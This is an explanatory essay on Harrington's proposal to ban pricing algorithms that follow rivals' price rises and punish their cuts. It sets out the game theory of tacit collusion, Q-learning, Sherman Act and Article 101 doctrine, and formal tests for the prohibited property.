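# Prohibiting pricing algorithms that punish rivals' price cuts

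## What is price collusion, and why is collusion between learning algorithms hard to prohibit?

Price collusion is conduct by which competing firms hold their prices above the level that competition would produce. Modern competition law punishes firms that agree on prices. A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a price from inputs such as cost, demand and rivals' past prices. When firms use pricing algorithms that learn from experience, the law is hard to apply because the algorithms may arrive at high prices without anyone having agreed to anything. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms because of how they behave. The best-known candidate is an algorithm that follows a rival's price rises and retaliates against its price cuts.

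### A market with two prices

Harrington explains the economics using two firms, I and II, that sell identical products, such as two online booksellers. In each period, a firm charges either a low price or a high one. The table shows the resulting profits, with firm I's first.

| | Firm II prices low | Firm II prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Firm I prices low | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| Firm I prices high | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

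If firm II prices low, firm I earns 2 by also pricing low and 1 by pricing high. If firm II prices high, firm I earns 6 by pricing low and 4 by pricing high. Firm I therefore makes more current profit by pricing low, whatever firm II does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same holds for firm II. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both price low and earn 2 each.

The low price is the competitive price in this market, at which each firm maximises its own current profit given what its rivals charge (the one-period Nash equilibrium). It can be above cost, because a firm can have some market power without help from its rivals. Any price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive.

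Both firms would prefer to earn 4. Either can raise its price at any time, but if it does so alone, its profit falls from 2 to 1. It has to get the other firm to raise its price too and keep it high, even though undercutting a high-priced rival earns 6.

Firms that meet repeatedly in the same market can sustain high prices by making tomorrow's price depend on today's. Suppose firm II follows a "grim" rule, under which it prices high as long as both firms have always priced high, and prices low for ever after any low price. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight firm I gives to next period's profit relative to today's. If firm I keeps its price high, its long-run profit is 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + ... = 4/(1 − δ). If it undercuts, it earns 6 once and at most 2 in every later period, for a total of at most 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as profitable whenever δ is ½ or more. Firms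 that reset their prices every day or every minute give next period's profit nearly full weight, so their δ is well above ½.

Other rules can do the same work. If a firm's price depends only on what both firms charged in the previous period, there are four possible situations, and a rule is complete once it assigns a price to each. Here are four such rules from firm I's side:

| Last period's prices (I, II) | Always low | Tit-for-tat | One-period punishment | Grim |
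|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | low | high | high | high |
| high, low | low | low | low | low |
| low, high | low | high | low | low |
| low, low | low | low | high | low |

Tit-for-tat copies the rival's last price. A firm that undercuts a tit-for-tat rival once and then returns to the high price earns 6 and then 1, instead of 4 and 4, so undercutting does not pay if δ is at least ⅔. Under the one-period rule, both firms charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price. Harrington writes that this rule is the best reply to itself if a firm gives enough weight to future profits, but it narrowly fails with the profits in his table. Undercutting earns 6 and then 2, while keeping the high price earns 4 and then 4. The sums are equal, so a firm that discounts the future at all will undercut. Two periods of low prices would be enough to deter undercutting for any δ above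 about 0.62. Whether a punishment works therefore depends on how long and how harsh it is.

### Why economists define collusion by the scheme and not by the price

Each of these rules except "always low" contains a reward-punishment scheme, in which a firm responds to a rival's high price with high prices and to a rival's price cut with conduct that lowers the rival's profit. Harrington defines collusion as firms in a market using such schemes to sustain a supracompetitive outcome. The punishment can be something other than a return to competitive prices. For example, firms might price below cost for a short time and then raise prices again, or they might move into the offender's territory and take its customers.

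Colluding firms differ from other firms with high prices in that there is a causal link between what one firm charges today and what the others will do tomorrow. High prices alone don't define collusion, because they can have other causes. Firms that lobby a government into imposing a price floor get supracompetitive prices without colluding with each other. A single firm can also set a supracompetitive price if it is willing to lose money by doing so.

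Harrington compares the arrangement to a contract that no court will enforce, so the parties must have an interest in keeping it. The penalty must be severe enough to outweigh the gain from undercutting, which is the condition on δ worked out above. It must also be credible, meaning that the punishing firm must find it worthwhile to carry out. The grim rule's penalty is credible in the two-price market because a firm that expects its rival to price low does best by pricing low too. No firm would start colluding unless it believed that the others were doing the same, so collusion between people involves some mutual understanding.

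A successful scheme also leaves little evidence. If the threat of retaliation works, no firm undercuts the others, so there is nothing to retaliate against and recorded prices stay constant at the high level. Two firms that priced high regardless of each other would produce the same record, though on this definition they would not be colluding.

### How a learning algorithm arrives at a pricing rule

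A programmer could write any of the four rules directly into a pricing algorithm. The harder case for the law is a learning algorithm, a program that adjusts the pricing algorithm based on the profit the pricing algorithm earns. Harrington's example is Q-learning, a standard method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error.

Q-learning works from a table. In the two-price market the table has a row for each of the four situations and a column for each of the two prices, which makes eight entries. Each entry is a running estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. In every period the program looks up the current situation and charges the price with the higher entry, except that with some small probability it experiments and charges the other one. It then records its profit, observes the new situation,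 and revises the single entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest entry in the new situation)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The other seven entries stay as they were.

Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and the rival follows the grim rule. Both firms priced high last period. The program now tries the low price, whose entry is 30, and earns 6. The rival will price low from now on, so the best available entry is about 20, the value of earning 2 for ever. The target is therefore 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 24, and the entry falls from 30 to 29.4. Repeating the experiment from the same starting point moves the entry towards 24, whereas pricing high for ever is worth 40. The program ends up keeping its price high because undercutting led to lower profits overall, and it never contains a representation of a threat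 or a partner.

Experiments sacrifice little profit at the beginning, when the program's rule is poor anyway, but more once it has found a good one, so designers usually make them rarer over time. The rule that remains, which sets a price for each situation, is the learned policy. If the rival's pricing algorithm stays fixed, Q-learning will eventually find the most profitable policy against it. When two programs learn at the same time, each one's best policy shifts as the other's changes, so they may never settle. If they do settle, more than one outcome is possible; for example, both may always price low, or both may use reward-punishment schemes. Simulations of very simple markets have ended in high prices. Harrington treated it as an open question whether the same happens in real markets, and he was sceptical of anyone who claimed to know.

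### What the law prohibits

Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. A violation is a felony, now punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Courts have since treated "contract", "combination" and "conspiracy" as one concept, an agreement to limit competition. The Supreme Court has described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

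European law is slightly broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by associations of firms, and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. In its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), the European Commission treats an agreement as a "concurrence of wills" to cooperate. Firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition without reaching an agreement. Even this broader category therefore depends on what the firms knew.

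These formulas resemble the economist's idea of collusion, which also involves a common scheme and a mutual understanding. But collusion in the economist's sense is legal under American law. In Harrington's account, communication leads to collusion, which leads to supracompetitive prices, and only the communication exposes firms to liability. Judge Richard Posner wrote of section 1 in 2010 that "it just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". Firms break no law if they reach high prices by watching one another, without communicating about it. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism or tacit collusion.

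Courts settled on communication as the test for collusion largely because they can find evidence of it. When one petrol station raises its price and the station opposite follows, both may simply be passing on a higher wholesale price, as competitors would. Or the first station may have been inviting the second to join it at a higher price, and the second may have accepted for fear that the first would otherwise lower its price again. The prices are the same in either case, and a court cannot observe the managers' reasons. American courts therefore want evidence that tends to exclude independent action, and plaintiffs who succeed have almost always shown some overt act of communication. This can fall well short of an explicit offer and acceptance, as long as one firm expressed an intention and others relied on it.

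The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 1993 wood pulp judgment, *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio and others v Commission*. It held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if nothing else plausibly explains it, and that firms keep the right to "adapt themselves intelligently" to the market. Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* notes that they may not do so through direct or indirect contact with each other.

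Even a court that knew exactly why prices were high would face another obstacle, which Judge Stephen Breyer (1988) identified in *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute*. Clamp-All, which made couplings for joining pipes, sued a trade association and several of its members, who had published identical price lists for a competing coupling. The members conceded that each of them had copied the industry leader's list. Breyer, then on a federal appeals court, found this unremarkable in an industry with few firms. A firm that lists a higher price than the leader may lose customers, and one that lists a lower price may find that its rivals match it, leaving them all worse off, so each firm has enough reason of its own to follow the leader.

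Breyer wrote that such pricing was undesirable, but he thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". He argued that no court could sensibly order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". His argument is strong because a manager cannot choose a price without some view of what rivals will charge, and even the competitive price is a best response to other firms' prices. A court that issued such an order could not check whether the manager had obeyed, since it would see the new price but not the reasoning behind it. The court could set the price itself, but it would then be regulating prices.

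But Breyer's own opinion contains an exception. Under "basing-point" pricing, every seller charges for freight as if the goods came from one fixed city, wherever its factory stands. This makes hidden delivery discounts easy to spot, which helps firms enforce high prices. American agencies have banned the practice even where firms adopted it without an agreement, because the agencies believed they could write a workable order against it. The objection in *Clamp-All* is therefore practical. The law has tolerated interdependent pricing where nobody could specify what a firm must stop doing.

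### High prices with no agreement

Harrington's paper opens with a story about the two firms. The manager of firm I is unhappy with her margins, so she buys a learning algorithm. She does not understand how it works and plans to judge it by its results after a few months. She does not know that the manager of firm II has done the same. Profits dip a little at first as the algorithms experiment. Then prices rise, profits follow, and both settle above their old levels. Each manager independently decides to keep the algorithm.

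Harrington concludes that neither firm has violated section 1. The programs used only ordinary market data such as past prices and sales, so there was no overt act of communication. The managers did not foresee the outcome, so they had no mutual understanding to limit competition. To argue that the programs themselves had no agreement either, Harrington cites the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a closed room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Searle argued that a program likewise manipulates symbols without understanding them. If so, two programs cannot have a meeting of minds. Philosophers dispute Searle's argument, but Harrington's legal conclusion does not depend on it. Someone who believes that programs can understand would still have to show a court that two programs understood each other's intentions, and Harrington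 doubts that any court would accept this.

The US Department of Justice took a similar view in 2017, stating that independent adoption of similar pricing algorithms was unlikely to create liability. Harrington also quotes Gosselin and colleagues, who disagreed that same year, arguing that software is always the product of its programmers, who can program it to comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that compliance means the same thing for software as for human managers. A program would break the law by sending its rivals coded messages, but not by coordinating through its prices alone, which managers may lawfully do.

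According to the European Commission, a firm cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming its algorithm, because the algorithm remains under its control much as an employee does. But the pricing must be illegal in the first place, and the Commission accepts that firms may independently use algorithms to monitor competitors' prices and inform their own. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) describes an easy case in which two British poster sellers used software to keep to prices they had already agreed, so the competition authority could treat the software as the tool of an ordinary cartel. The hard case is when firms separately deploy self-learning algorithms that converge on high prices, because there is no agreement or concerted practice, which Article 101 requires. Brambilla argues that courts should interpret Article 101 according to its purpose so that it covers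 such conduct. She reports that there is no documented case of it so far, and that no EU or national authority has penalised a firm on this basis.

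## What does the proposal prohibit, and what is the argument for it?

Harrington's proposal would make it illegal to use certain pricing algorithms, even if the firms using them had not agreed or communicated with each other. A court would only have to find that a firm's pricing algorithm had a prohibited property, meaning a feature of its behaviour that the law had declared illegal. Harrington published the proposal in the 2018 volume of the *Journal of Competition Law and Economics*, after circulating a fuller draft that May.

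The ban would be per se, meaning that the conduct is illegal in itself. An agency would have to prove only that an algorithm had the prohibited property, not that prices had risen, and the firm could not defend itself by pointing to benefits. Under the alternative, the "rule of reason", a court weighs a practice's harm against its benefits. Harrington would accept that weaker standard if research showed it was better. He suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission could enforce either version under its existing power against "unfair methods of competition".

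An agency could prove its case by reading the algorithm's code or by dynamic testing, which means running the algorithm on chosen inputs and recording the prices it produces.

Harrington illustrates the ban with the two-price market, where it would prohibit any pricing algorithm whose price depends on the rival's past prices. Tit-for-tat, the one-period punishment and the grim rule would all be illegal. "Always low" and "always high" would both be legal, because the ban applies to rules and leaves firms free to charge any price. But firms would have no reason to choose "always high". If neither firm's price can respond to the other's, a firm always earns more today by pricing low and loses nothing later, so both price low.

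Harrington says in a footnote that in practice he would not ban all dependence on rivals' past prices, because competing sellers also need to take account of what their rivals charge. The banned property must therefore be narrower for real markets, and in the published article he leaves it to researchers to identify. In his draft, he gives price matching as one candidate, but only to illustrate the kind of property he has in mind.

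### The steps of the argument

The case for the ban has five premises:

1. Collusion is the use of a reward-punishment scheme, and high prices are its result.
2. Courts tolerate collusion without communication because they cannot see a manager's strategy.
3. An investigator can see a program's strategy.
4. Some property is common among pricing algorithms that collude and rare among those that compete.
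5. Banning that property would lower prices without sacrificing much efficiency.

Harrington argues for the definition of collusion and for the contrast between managers and programs. He calls his argument that a separating property exists a "first cut", and he leaves it to future research to identify the property and determine the effects of banning it.

He also assumes that learning algorithms can come to collude, and the evidence for this is stronger now than when he wrote. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learning programs in a standard simulated market consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. The programs punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) lists several other studies in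 which learning algorithms reached prices above the competitive level. Fisher (2025) reports the same of pricing programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These studies do not establish how often algorithms collude in real markets, where Brambilla knew of no documented case.

Harrington anticipates the objection that it would be better to wait for such a case. He replies that judges would then have to invent a doctrine while the collusion continued, and that their mistakes would bind later courts. This is a good reason to do the research early, but a weaker reason to enact a ban early, since a badly chosen statute would also be hard to undo.

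### Why a program differs from a manager

The economist's definition of collusion suits this purpose because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Harrington points out that one firm can cause another to price high without intending to or even knowing it. Two programs can therefore collude under this definition even if, as Searle argued, programs understand nothing.

Courts could have adopted the same definition for managers and convicted firms on economic evidence alone. Harrington gives two reasons why this would have done harm. If parallel price changes were enough for a conviction and two competitors' costs fell at the same time, one of them would delay its price cut to avoid looking like a conspirator, and its customers would pay more in the meantime. Convicting competing firms would also weaken deterrence, because a firm is deterred from colluding only if colluding makes punishment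 more likely.

He argues that these errors explain why the law had to take the form it did, but he does not claim that judges reasoned this way. He thinks managers who admitted to conscious parallelism would have violated section 1, since an admission removes the danger of convicting the innocent. So in his account, the conduct is objectionable however the firms arrive at it, but it is hard to prove.

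Communication between rivals is better evidence of collusion than prices are. In September 1974 John Foley, who ran an estate agency in Montgomery County, held a dinner for nine leading competitors and announced that he was raising his commission from 6% to 7%. Many of the guests did the same in the following months, and the case ended in convictions. Harrington accepts that a competing firm may want its rivals to know about a price rise so that they raise theirs sooner. But it could announce the rise publicly, so a ban on private announcements would do it little harm. Communication is useful evidence because competing firms seldom need it and can easily avoid it. A prohibited property of algorithms would have to meet the same two conditions.

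Harrington's statement that a program's rule is "written down in the algorithm's code" is nearly true for Q-learning. In the two-price market, an investigator can look at the eight entries and see which price has the higher entry in each situation. If the high price has the higher entry only when both firms priced high last period, the program is following the grim rule. But many learning programs use deep neural networks, which set prices through a long calculation that nobody can read as a rule. Harrington concedes that reading code is unlikely to work in practice, so his proposal depends on dynamic testing.

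A threat that deters rivals from cutting prices leaves no punishment in the market record, but an investigator with a copy of the algorithm can feed it a hypothetical price cut and see how it responds. In a cartel case against managers, an investigator could only ask a manager what she would have done, and she might not know or might lie.

The use of pricing algorithms also weakens Breyer's objection that no court could sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Harrington argues that a firm can program an algorithm to avoid specified kinds of interdependent pricing, and that an agency can check that it has done so. The court order would still have to specify which kinds of pricing the algorithm must avoid.

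### How good does a definition have to be?

A definition of the prohibited property can fail by missing algorithms that collude or by catching algorithms that compete. Widening the definition reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. Harrington measures a definition by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance that it flags a colluding algorithm) ÷ (chance that it flags a competing algorithm)

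A ratio of 1 means that the property is equally common in both groups, so finding it provides no information. Suppose a definition flags 80% of colluding algorithms and 20% of competing ones. Its ratio is 4, which sounds respectable. But suppose also that only 5% of algorithms collude, and that a regulator tests 1,000 of them:

| | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 50 | 40 |
| Competing | 950 | 190 |
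| Total | 1,000 | 230 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged algorithms collude, or about 17%. The odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the odds before are 1 to 19 and the ratio is 4, so the odds after are 4 to 19. For a flagged algorithm to be more likely collusive than not, the ratio would have to exceed 19. The regulator could instead test only in markets where it had grounds for suspicion. If half of the algorithms there colluded, 80% of those flagged under the same definition would be collusive.

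A higher ratio is not always better. A very narrow definition that flags 2% of colluding algorithms and 0.1% of competing ones has a ratio of 20 but misses 98% of the colluding algorithms. Harrington therefore looks for a "reasonably high" ratio, and cites the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, who showed that maximising it can be harmful.

The ratio also leaves out how much a ban would harm each competing firm it catches. Under a per se rule, the 190 competing firms in the example would be guilty, because the property itself is the offence. If they could easily remove it without making their prices worse, most would do so before anyone tested them, and little harm would result. But if the property helped them set better prices, removing it would hurt them and might hurt their customers. A definition with a modest ratio could therefore be acceptable if competitors had no use for the property, and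 one with a higher ratio could be harmful if the few competitors it caught depended on it.

Harrington says his approach would fail if every property that helps firms collude also made their pricing more efficient, because every definition would then have a low ratio. A court would have to either insist on a high ratio and never apply the law, or accept a low one and discourage competition.

### Are the useful features different from the collusive ones?

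Harrington thinks this can be avoided, because firms adopt pricing software for reasons that have little to do with influencing rivals. He lists four benefits: estimating demand, finding the best price for current conditions, adjusting quickly when conditions change, and tailoring prices to individual customers.

Some learning algorithms estimate demand with one component and choose prices with another. The estimating component may use rivals' past prices, because those prices affect how much the firm sells, and a sophisticated version may forecast rivals' next prices. Harrington argues that neither use is an attempt to influence rivals' prices. Many of these algorithms also vary their prices at random to learn how customers respond, which should make it harder for firms to settle on a common high price.

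Personalized prices also make collusion harder, because a rival that collects prices from a firm's website does not see what each customer pays and so cannot easily tell whether the firm is undercutting it. Home Depot, Orbitz and Staples have all based prices on information such as a visitor's location, browsing history or use of a mobile phone.

The argument is weaker for fast adjustment. Harrington says only that it is not directly relevant to generating collusion, but a firm that can respond quickly to market conditions can also respond quickly to a price cut. A firm that undercuts a rival earns extra profit only until the rival responds, so it gains almost nothing if the response takes a minute rather than a day. The same speed that makes pricing more efficient therefore makes punishment more effective. A law could not sensibly ban speed, so it would have to distinguish between fast reactions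 by their size or direction.

Harrington's distinction between taking account of rivals' prices and influencing them is also hard for an investigator to apply. An algorithm may cut its price after a rival's cut because that maximises its current profit. If the rival's algorithm learns that its cuts are always followed by a cut in response, it may stop making them. The first algorithm has then influenced the second, although nobody designed it to. By his own account, causation does not require intent, so an investigator cannot use the purpose of a reaction to decide whether it is collusive.

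A feature with a competitive purpose can also harm consumers. Harrington acknowledges that charging customers different prices can raise or lower overall welfare, but he sets the question aside and presumes that the law should protect any feature with a competitive rationale. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that algorithmic pricing can raise prices in competitive markets without collusion, and that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start the process. If so, a ban that targets only collusion would leave much of the harm in place.

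### The research programme

Harrington models his research programme on work to make machine learning fair. A bank may want software that predicts loan defaults without using an applicant's race. Removing race from the data may not be enough, because the software can infer it from address, income and education. Similarly, a pricing program that never receives its rivals' prices can still detect a drop in its own sales, which often happens when a rival undercuts it.

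He proposes three steps. Researchers would first build simulated markets in which learning algorithms sometimes reach competitive prices and sometimes higher ones, using various algorithms and market conditions. They would then inspect or test the resulting pricing algorithms to find properties that are present when prices are high and absent when prices are competitive. Finally, they would rerun the simulations with the learning algorithms barred from using pricing algorithms that have those properties.

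Harrington reports an early simulation study in which the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors put two Q-learning programs in the two-price market. Each program started with entries that favoured the low price in every situation. They ran 1,000 simulations of a million periods each. The programs competed in 18.3% of the simulations and used some collusive rule in more than half, most often the one-period punishment. Learning to collude took 165,000 periods on average, or about 115 days if the programs change their prices every minute.

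In this simple market, the prohibition would apply to programs whose prices depend on the rival's last price. Barring that dependence means removing the rival's last price from the program's description of its situation, which reduces the table from four rows to two. When both programs are restricted this way, neither has a lasting reason to price high, but the rerun would have to show whether they learn to price low.

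The rerun is the most valuable step because it tests whether the property causes high prices. A property might accompany high prices without causing them, and banning it would then achieve nothing. Harrington would count a ban as successful if supracompetitive prices became rarer and competitive prices were undistorted. The Harrington draft defines the first condition exactly: for any given price, the ban should never increase the chance that the market price is above it.

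Even with the rerun, the search for properties sorts simulations by whether prices were high, although high prices need not come from collusion. The Harrington draft cites work by William Cooper and co-authors in which a learning algorithm produced supracompetitive prices without any punishment, because its model of demand left out rivals' prices. Sorting by price would put such an algorithm in the same group as the grim rule, and researchers might then find no property that the group shared. They would need to test each algorithm for punishment before grouping it.

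Any likelihood ratio from a simulation also depends on the algorithms and markets that the researchers chose. Harrington recommends varying them, but this helps only if the simulated range resembles the algorithms firms use and the markets they compete in. Two years after the proposal, he and four co-authors were still calling on computer scientists, economists and legal scholars to help make the policy workable, in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

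### Could firms check their own algorithms?

A clear test would help firms as well as courts. Harrington suggests that a firm could program its learning algorithm to check periodically that the current pricing algorithm lacks the prohibited property. Where possible, the firm could also prevent the learning algorithm from selecting an illegal pricing algorithm.

This matters for fairness because the ban would apply to people like the manager in his opening story. It would be harsh to punish her for a rule she never chose and could not have recognised. If she can run the official test every night, she can comply without understanding the software. The test would also strengthen deterrence, since managers could predict which algorithms a court would condemn.

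How much protection this gives depends on the test. A learning algorithm keeps changing its pricing algorithm, so a pass in January is weak evidence of how it will behave in June, unless the relevant behaviour is stable or the firm repeats the test. Building the test into the learning process also carries a risk, because a learning algorithm that searches for the most profitable pricing algorithm among those that pass will keep any profitable punishment the test misses. Suppose the test checks only how a pricing algorithm responds in the period after a rival's price cut. One that waits a period and then prices low for three would pass, and if the firm changes its prices every minute, the delay would hardly weaken the threat.

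## Which reaction to a rival's price would be illegal?

A statute could prohibit algorithms that follow a rival's price rises and retaliate against its price cuts. A court would then have to decide how large a price drop counts as retaliation, and whether an algorithm that retaliates but never follows is legal. Those answers determine which pricing rules are illegal, even in the two-price market.

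### The property as a condition on a function

A court can treat a pricing algorithm as a function f(x, y, c, s) that gives the firm's next price, where x is the firm's own last price, y the rival's last price, c the firm's cost and s the state of demand. The court isolates the reaction to the rival by holding c and s fixed and changing only y. Otherwise, if a fall in wholesale prices led both firms to cut, it would look like one firm reacting to the other. The function needs x as well as y because a rival's price of $9 undercuts a firm that charged $10 but not one that charged $8.

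The simplest comparison starts from a period in which both firms charged the same price, p. The court looks at what the algorithm does next if the rival stays at p, cuts its price by k, or raises it by k. The table gives four versions of the prohibited property, leaving out c and s because they do not change. The examples assume that the algorithm stays at $10 if the rival does.

| Version | Condition | Example, starting from $10 each |
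|---|---|---|
| Any dependence | f(p, y) changes with y | charges different prices after $9 and after $11 |
| Price matching | f(p, y) = y | charges $9 after $9 and $11 after $11 |
| Stronger reaction to cuts | f(p, p) − f(p, p − k) > f(p, p + k) − f(p, p) | charges $8 after $9 but only $10.50 after $11 |
| Follow and punish | f(p, p − k) < f(p, p) < f(p, p + k) | charges less than $10 after $9 and more than $10 after $11 |

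Any algorithm that matches a rival's price exactly also meets the follow-and-punish condition, and any algorithm that meets that condition depends on the rival's price. An algorithm that reacts more strongly to price cuts than to price rises may or may not follow rises.

Harrington uses the "any dependence" version for the two-price market and rejects it for real ones. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) lists price matching, the stronger reaction to cuts, and retaliatory price wars as properties that an investigator should look for. All three come from economic theory and studies of human cartels. At the time, nobody knew whether algorithms could learn to match prices.

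The follow-and-punish version resembles "price matching plus", a strategy in *A theory of collusion with partial mutual understanding* (Harrington, 2017). A firm using it charges at least the highest price that any firm charged in the previous period, up to a cap. If any firm fails to do this, for example by undercutting, the others return to the competitive price for good. Harrington was modelling what colluding firms might believe about each other and did not propose the strategy as a legal definition.

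### What each version catches

In the two-price market, a rival can cut its price only from high to low and raise it only from low to high. "Always low" reacts to neither change. Tit-for-tat, the grim rule and the one-period punishment rule all price low after a cut, but they differ in how they react to a rise. Tit-for-tat prices high after a rise. If both firms priced low and the rival then raises its price alone, the grim rule keeps pricing low. The one-period punishment rule also prices low after such a rise, although it would have priced high if the rival had stayed low.

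| Rule | Any dependence | Price matching | Stronger reaction to cuts | Follow and punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | no | no | no | no |
| Tit-for-tat | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One-period punishment | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grim | yes | no | yes | no |

The "yes" for the one-period rule in the fourth column depends on how the court measures a reaction. The rule moves its own price towards the rival's after a cut and away from it after a rise, so it follows cuts more than rises. A court that measured only the size of each movement would find the two reactions equal and allow the rule.

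The follow-and-punish version bans only tit-for-tat. The stronger-reaction version bans the other two reactive rules but allows tit-for-tat, which moves one step down after a cut and one step up after a rise. Either version alone would leave some reward-punishment schemes legal. Banning rules with either property would cover all three reactive rules, but in this market the "any dependence" version already does that.

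"Price matching" is also ambiguous, because a firm can match price cuts without matching rises. *Tacit collusion with price-matching punishments* (Lu and Wright, 2010) studies firms that match the lowest price anyone charged in the previous period. With only two prices, this is the grim rule, under which a firm charges the high price if both firms did so in the previous period and the low price otherwise. A ban on any rule that matches cuts would catch all three reactive rules. A ban on only those rules that match both cuts and rises would catch just tit-for-tat.

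Garrod's *Collusive Price Rigidity under Price-Matching Punishments* also models firms that match lower prices but not higher ones. Their costs move at random between two levels. If the two levels are close enough, the firms' best collusive prices stay fixed as costs change. One sign of such an algorithm would therefore be that its price doesn't respond to cost, c. A court that varied only the rival's price, y, would miss this.

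The one-period rule is the most serious omission from the follow-and-punish version, because programs used it more than any other collusive rule in the early simulations of this market. Harrington reports that they used it in 43% of periods.

### What following a rise contributes

The case for including price rises in the definition is that firms can reach high prices more easily if they follow each other's rises. Suppose both firms are pricing low and firm I raises its price alone. It earns 1 instead of 2 in that period. If firm II uses tit-for-tat, it prices high from the next period on, and firm I then earns 4 instead of 2 for as long as both prices stay high. That later gain is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which covers the initial loss of 1 if δ is at least ⅓. If firm II uses the grim rule, it never follows, and firm I loses 1 in every period that it keeps its price high.

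A firm that raises its price first can lose many sales before its rivals follow. Harrington's 2017 paper cites research on petrol stations in Quebec City, where a station charging more than two cents above the city's lowest price lost 35% to 50% of its daily sales. In Perth, Australia, Shell led more than 85% of price rises until a new law required stations to set their prices a day ahead and hold them for 24 hours. Rivals could then no longer follow within hours, and the three large firms began to share the cost of leading. Leading costs a firm much less when its rivals' algorithms follow within a minute.

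In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission pursued U-Haul for inviting Budget, a rival in truck rental, to collude. U-Haul's chief executive had complained to analysts that Budget was undercutting the company, and he had proposed that the industry move to price leadership, in which firms follow a leader's prices.

Firms that have already reached a high price can keep it there without matching each other's price rises. In Harrington's model, firms that know only that rises will be followed stop raising prices when another rise would lose the leader more current profit than it would earn back later. He proves that the price they reach is below the highest price the same punishment could sustain if they had started there. Lu and Wright similarly find that, under their rule, the highest price firms can sustain by matching only cuts equals the single equilibrium price when they match rises too, so matching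 rises does not increase the highest price they can sustain.

Learning algorithms can reach high prices without a leader because they experiment. Two programs may happen to try the high price in the same period, and if each punishes price cuts, lowering the price may not benefit either one. A definition of collusion that required one firm to follow another's price increase would treat one route to high prices as essential.

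Reluctance to follow a rival's price rise can be a sign of collusion. A trigger rule starts a punishment when a firm leaves an expected course, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) notes that such a rule may react to any departure, including an upward one. The one-period rule, for example, responds to a lone price rise with a low price.

The same row of the table also determines what a firm does after its own price cut. Last period's prices may be "firm I low, firm II high" because firm II raised its price alone or because firm I undercut it. A rule based only on last period's prices must respond the same way in both cases. Under tit-for-tat, firm I prices high, which follows firm II's rise in the first case and ends the undercutting in the second. Under the grim and one-period rules, firm I prices low, so a firm that has undercut its rival also prices low during the punishment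 that follows.

A post on the Oxford Law Blogs treats this reaction to one's own last price as "a distinctive sign of genuine collusion". In the experiment it describes, researchers forced one program to cut its price, and the program kept its price down in the next period even though its rival had charged the collusive price. A program that responded only to its rival would have raised its price again. In the two-price market, the grim and one-period rules show this sign. Tit-for-tat does not, because its price never depends on its own last price, x. The follow-and-punish version therefore exempts exactly the rules that show the sign.

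A longer memory would remove the ambiguity, because the algorithm could distinguish a rival's price rise from its own price cut. Price matching plus needs such a memory because it must price high after a rival alone raises its price but low after either firm has undercut the other. A court would have to give the algorithm several periods of past prices to test for price matching plus, or to catch an algorithm that waits a period before punishing.

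### When does a punishment make a cut unprofitable?

All three reactive rules lower the price after a rival's cut, but this deters the rival only if it loses at least as much long-run profit from the punishment as it gained from the cut. Harrington (2015), in *Theory of Collusion*, writes the condition for the grim rule as

δ × (value of continued collusion − value of competition) ≥ profit from undercutting − profit from colluding

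In the two-price market, a firm that undercuts gains 6 − 4 = 2 in the current period. The earlier thresholds for δ come from comparing this gain with what the firm loses later.

| Rival's rule | Undercutter's profits after the cut, instead of 4 each period | Loss, in today's terms | Deters if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1, then 4 again | 3δ | 3δ ≥ 2, so δ ≥ ⅔ |
| One-period punishment | 2, then 4 again | 2δ | 2δ ≥ 2, so never if δ < 1 |
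| Grim | 2 for ever | 2δ/(1 − δ) | 2δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), so δ ≥ ½ |

The table assumes that the undercutter goes back to cooperating as soon as the rule lets it.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes a punishment scheme as one that responds to departures, tracks the opponent it is meant to discipline, and deters deviation by making it unprofitable. By this standard, the one-period rule does not qualify in the two-price market, because it punishes every cut without deterring any. Requiring deterrence in the follow-and-punish version of the prohibition would narrow it further, since tit-for-tat would be legal whenever δ was below ⅔.

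Requiring deterrence would protect firms whose reactions have no effect on their rivals, but a strict requirement would make guilt depend on tiny differences. Under the one-period rule, undercutting raises long-run profit by 2 − 2δ. If δ is 0.99, the gain is 0.02, or half of one per cent of a single period's collusive profit. A program that learns from noisy experience could easily fail to detect it.

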